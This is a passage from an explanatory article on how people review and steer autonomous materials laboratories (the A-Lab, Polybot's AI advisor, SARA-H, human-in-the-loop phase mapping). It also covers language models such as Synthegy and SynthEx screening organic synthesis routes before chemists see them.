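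Reviewing candidates instead of individual experiments often saves time, because one candidate can need many experiments. The A-Lab ran 353 recipes for 58 targets in 17 days. At ten minutes per review, checking every recipe would have taken about three and a half hours a day, while checking every target once would have taken less than ten hours for the whole campaign. It would be sensible for people to approve each new material along with limits on its ingredients, temperature and batch size. The robots could then vary the recipe within those limits, and anything outside them would go back to a reviewer.

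### Steering a search

Approving a candidate means deciding whether the laboratory should make that material. A person can also steer the search by changing its goal, its range or the model that guides it. A team shouldn't count steering as review, because a person can steer well without looking at any individual candidate. Three systems show how people can share control with the software.

#### The AI advisor

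Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, used Polybot, a robotic laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, to try to improve a plastic that conducts both ions and electrons. The laboratory tried 64 of 4,320 possible combinations of conditions. Software called the AI advisor monitored progress and alerted the researchers when progress declined. The researchers then changed the prediction model and the range of the search.

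The best result after the change was about 30% better than the best one with the earlier model, and 150% better than a film made by ordinary spin-coating, in which a spinning plate spreads the liquid. The 150% gain reflects the whole project, including the robots, so the 30% gain is a closer measure of the intervention, though it also includes any improvement that more experiments with the old model would have brought.

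The researchers could ignore the advisor, but it couldn't learn from their actions. In *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*, Chan told Dailing that the interaction is "mostly one-way" and that the team wants future versions to learn from what people do. That could save time, but the advisor might then learn the researchers' habits, as IBM's classifier does.

#### SARA-H

*Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) describes SARA-H, a system that lets people change the targets during a search. SARA-H heats narrow stripes of a thin film with a laser for a few milliseconds or less. The film cools so quickly that it can keep a crystal structure that normally exists only at high temperature. X-ray diffraction shows which phases have formed, and the software chooses the conditions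 for the next stripe.

For films of bismuth, titanium and oxygen, the researchers started with 12 possible phases. The software cycled through them, trying to make more of one phase in each round. After 45 rounds, the researchers removed the phases they thought the method couldn't make. After another 25, they kept only three for the last 50 rounds. These cuts let the software target each remaining phase more often, about 17 times in the last stage compared with about four in the first.

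The search mapped the conditions that produce two useful compounds. It also supported a prediction that adding bismuth to anatase, a form of titanium dioxide used in light-driven chemistry, keeps it from turning into the less useful rutile. Diffraction still shows whatever forms in each stripe, so a phase the researchers dropped too early could in principle turn up anyway, unlike a candidate rejected in an ordinary review.

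Chang and colleagues report that the system can find the best conditions two to five times faster than random sampling, but this comes from simulations of the software without a person changing the targets, so the speedup can't be credited to expert review. They expect a shorter list of phases to help, because the simulated software did better when it pursued one phase than when it cycled through all of them, but this assumes the person keeps the right phases. The original SARA, described in *Autonomous synthesis of metastable materials* (2021), had already mapped bismuth oxide more than 100 times faster than random or exhaustive searches. The newer version needed about 50 rounds for the same material instead of more than 70, mainly because diffraction provides more information than the optical measurements used before.

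#### Drawing on the map

Adams, McDannald and colleagues (2023), in *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping*, let users draw on a phase map, which shows the crystal structure that forms at each composition. A user can mark a likely boundary between two structures, or an area that probably has just one. The software then treats two compositions as more alike if they fall on the same side of the line:

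similarity = βₓ × closeness in composition + βᵥ × (1 if on the same side, 0 if not)

The two β values set how heavily the software weights each kind of information. A confident user can increase βᵥ. In the demonstration the two values were equal, so the drawing counted as much as the model's measure of similarity.

A user can also mark an area of interest. In one version, the software adds a bonus to experiments inside the area, but can still choose a very promising experiment elsewhere. In the version the team demonstrated, the software excluded everything outside the area, so a mistake could leave part of the map unexplored for the rest of the search.

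Adams and colleagues found a significant improvement "given appropriate human input". They simulated the search with existing data on iron, gallium and palladium, and drew lines close to the true boundaries. The result shows that the software can make good use of a nearly correct drawing, but not how often experts would draw one. The battery test showed that experts can be badly wrong about new materials.

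| System | What people controlled | What the software chose | What the reported gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advisor | Prediction model and search range | Each set of conditions | Best result after the change against the best before it, about 30% higher |
| SARA-H | List of target phases | Each laser treatment | Software against random sampling, two to five times faster in simulations |
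| Phase mapping | Likely boundaries and areas of interest | Each composition to measure | Nearly correct drawings against no drawings, in simulations |

None of these figures measures how well people judge individual candidates. The software could choose each experiment without human approval because people had already fixed the equipment, the ingredients and the range of conditions. A search that could propose any compound would still need someone to approve each new material.

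### Language models as first reviewers

Having a language model review the candidates first can also save time. Synthegy is a good test case, although it judges routes to organic molecules rather than inorganic crystals. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A chemist types a request, such as forming a particular ring early in the synthesis. Ordinary planning software proposes many routes, and a language model reads each one, comments on the steps and scores how well the route fits the request.

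In the team's early tests, the smallest model did no better than chance. Larger models did well on short routes but worse on long ones, of up to 50 reactions, where they sometimes grouped steps together and missed details. The best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

The team published the work in the journal *Matter* in 2026, with a test in which 36 independent chemists judged 368 pairs of routes. Synthegy agreed with them 71.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the judgements were independent, the true rate is probably between 66% and 76%. If each molecule in a pair was equally likely to win, the Novartis chemists agreed with one another on about 66% to 70% of pairs. Synthegy may therefore agree with chemists about as often as chemists agree with one another, although the two tasks were different.

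A model's rate of agreement with chemists can be very different from its rate of success in the laboratory. Suppose that, given two routes, the chemists pick the one that works better 70% of the time. A model that agrees with them on 71.2% of pairs could be right on anywhere from 41% to 99% of them. The low figure applies if the chemists were right every time the model disagreed with them, and the high figure if they were wrong every time.

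The chemists were also judging strategy, and a route can follow the requested strategy perfectly but fail at the third step. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) considers the comparison with experts stronger evidence than looking inside the model for signs of reasoning, but cautions against inferring that the model thinks like a chemist. The test by van Tilborg's team is more useful for predicting success because it compared a language model's choices with powders from a furnace.

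A language model can also change a proposal instead of just scoring it. In SynthEx, the planning system whose routes Armstrong and colleagues showed to chemists in a blinded test, one language-model agent writes a route and another looks for reactions that wouldn't work. A third repairs those steps without changing the overall strategy. This could spare human reviewers many simple errors. But if the agents share a gap in their chemical knowledge, the second agent may approve a bad reaction that the first one wrote. Human reviewers should see the original objection along with the repaired route, since the repair may not have resolved it.

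How much a model helps as first reviewer depends on what happens to the candidates it rates poorly. If it rejects them, the chemist never sees them, and the laboratory loses more good candidates, as it does when two human reviewers must both accept a candidate.

Even if the model only sorts the queue, low-ranked candidates can in practice be rejected. A chemist with four hours a day can review only 24 of 100 candidates at ten minutes each, and the other 76 go unreviewed unless the chemist has time for them later. The team could reserve four of the 24 places for candidates drawn at random from the rest of the queue, without telling the chemist which ones they are. If the chemist accepts those about as often as the model's top-ranked candidates, the sorting isn't saving much effort. The laboratory would still have to make some candidates from both groups to find out whether the model's ranking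 or the chemist's judgement was right.
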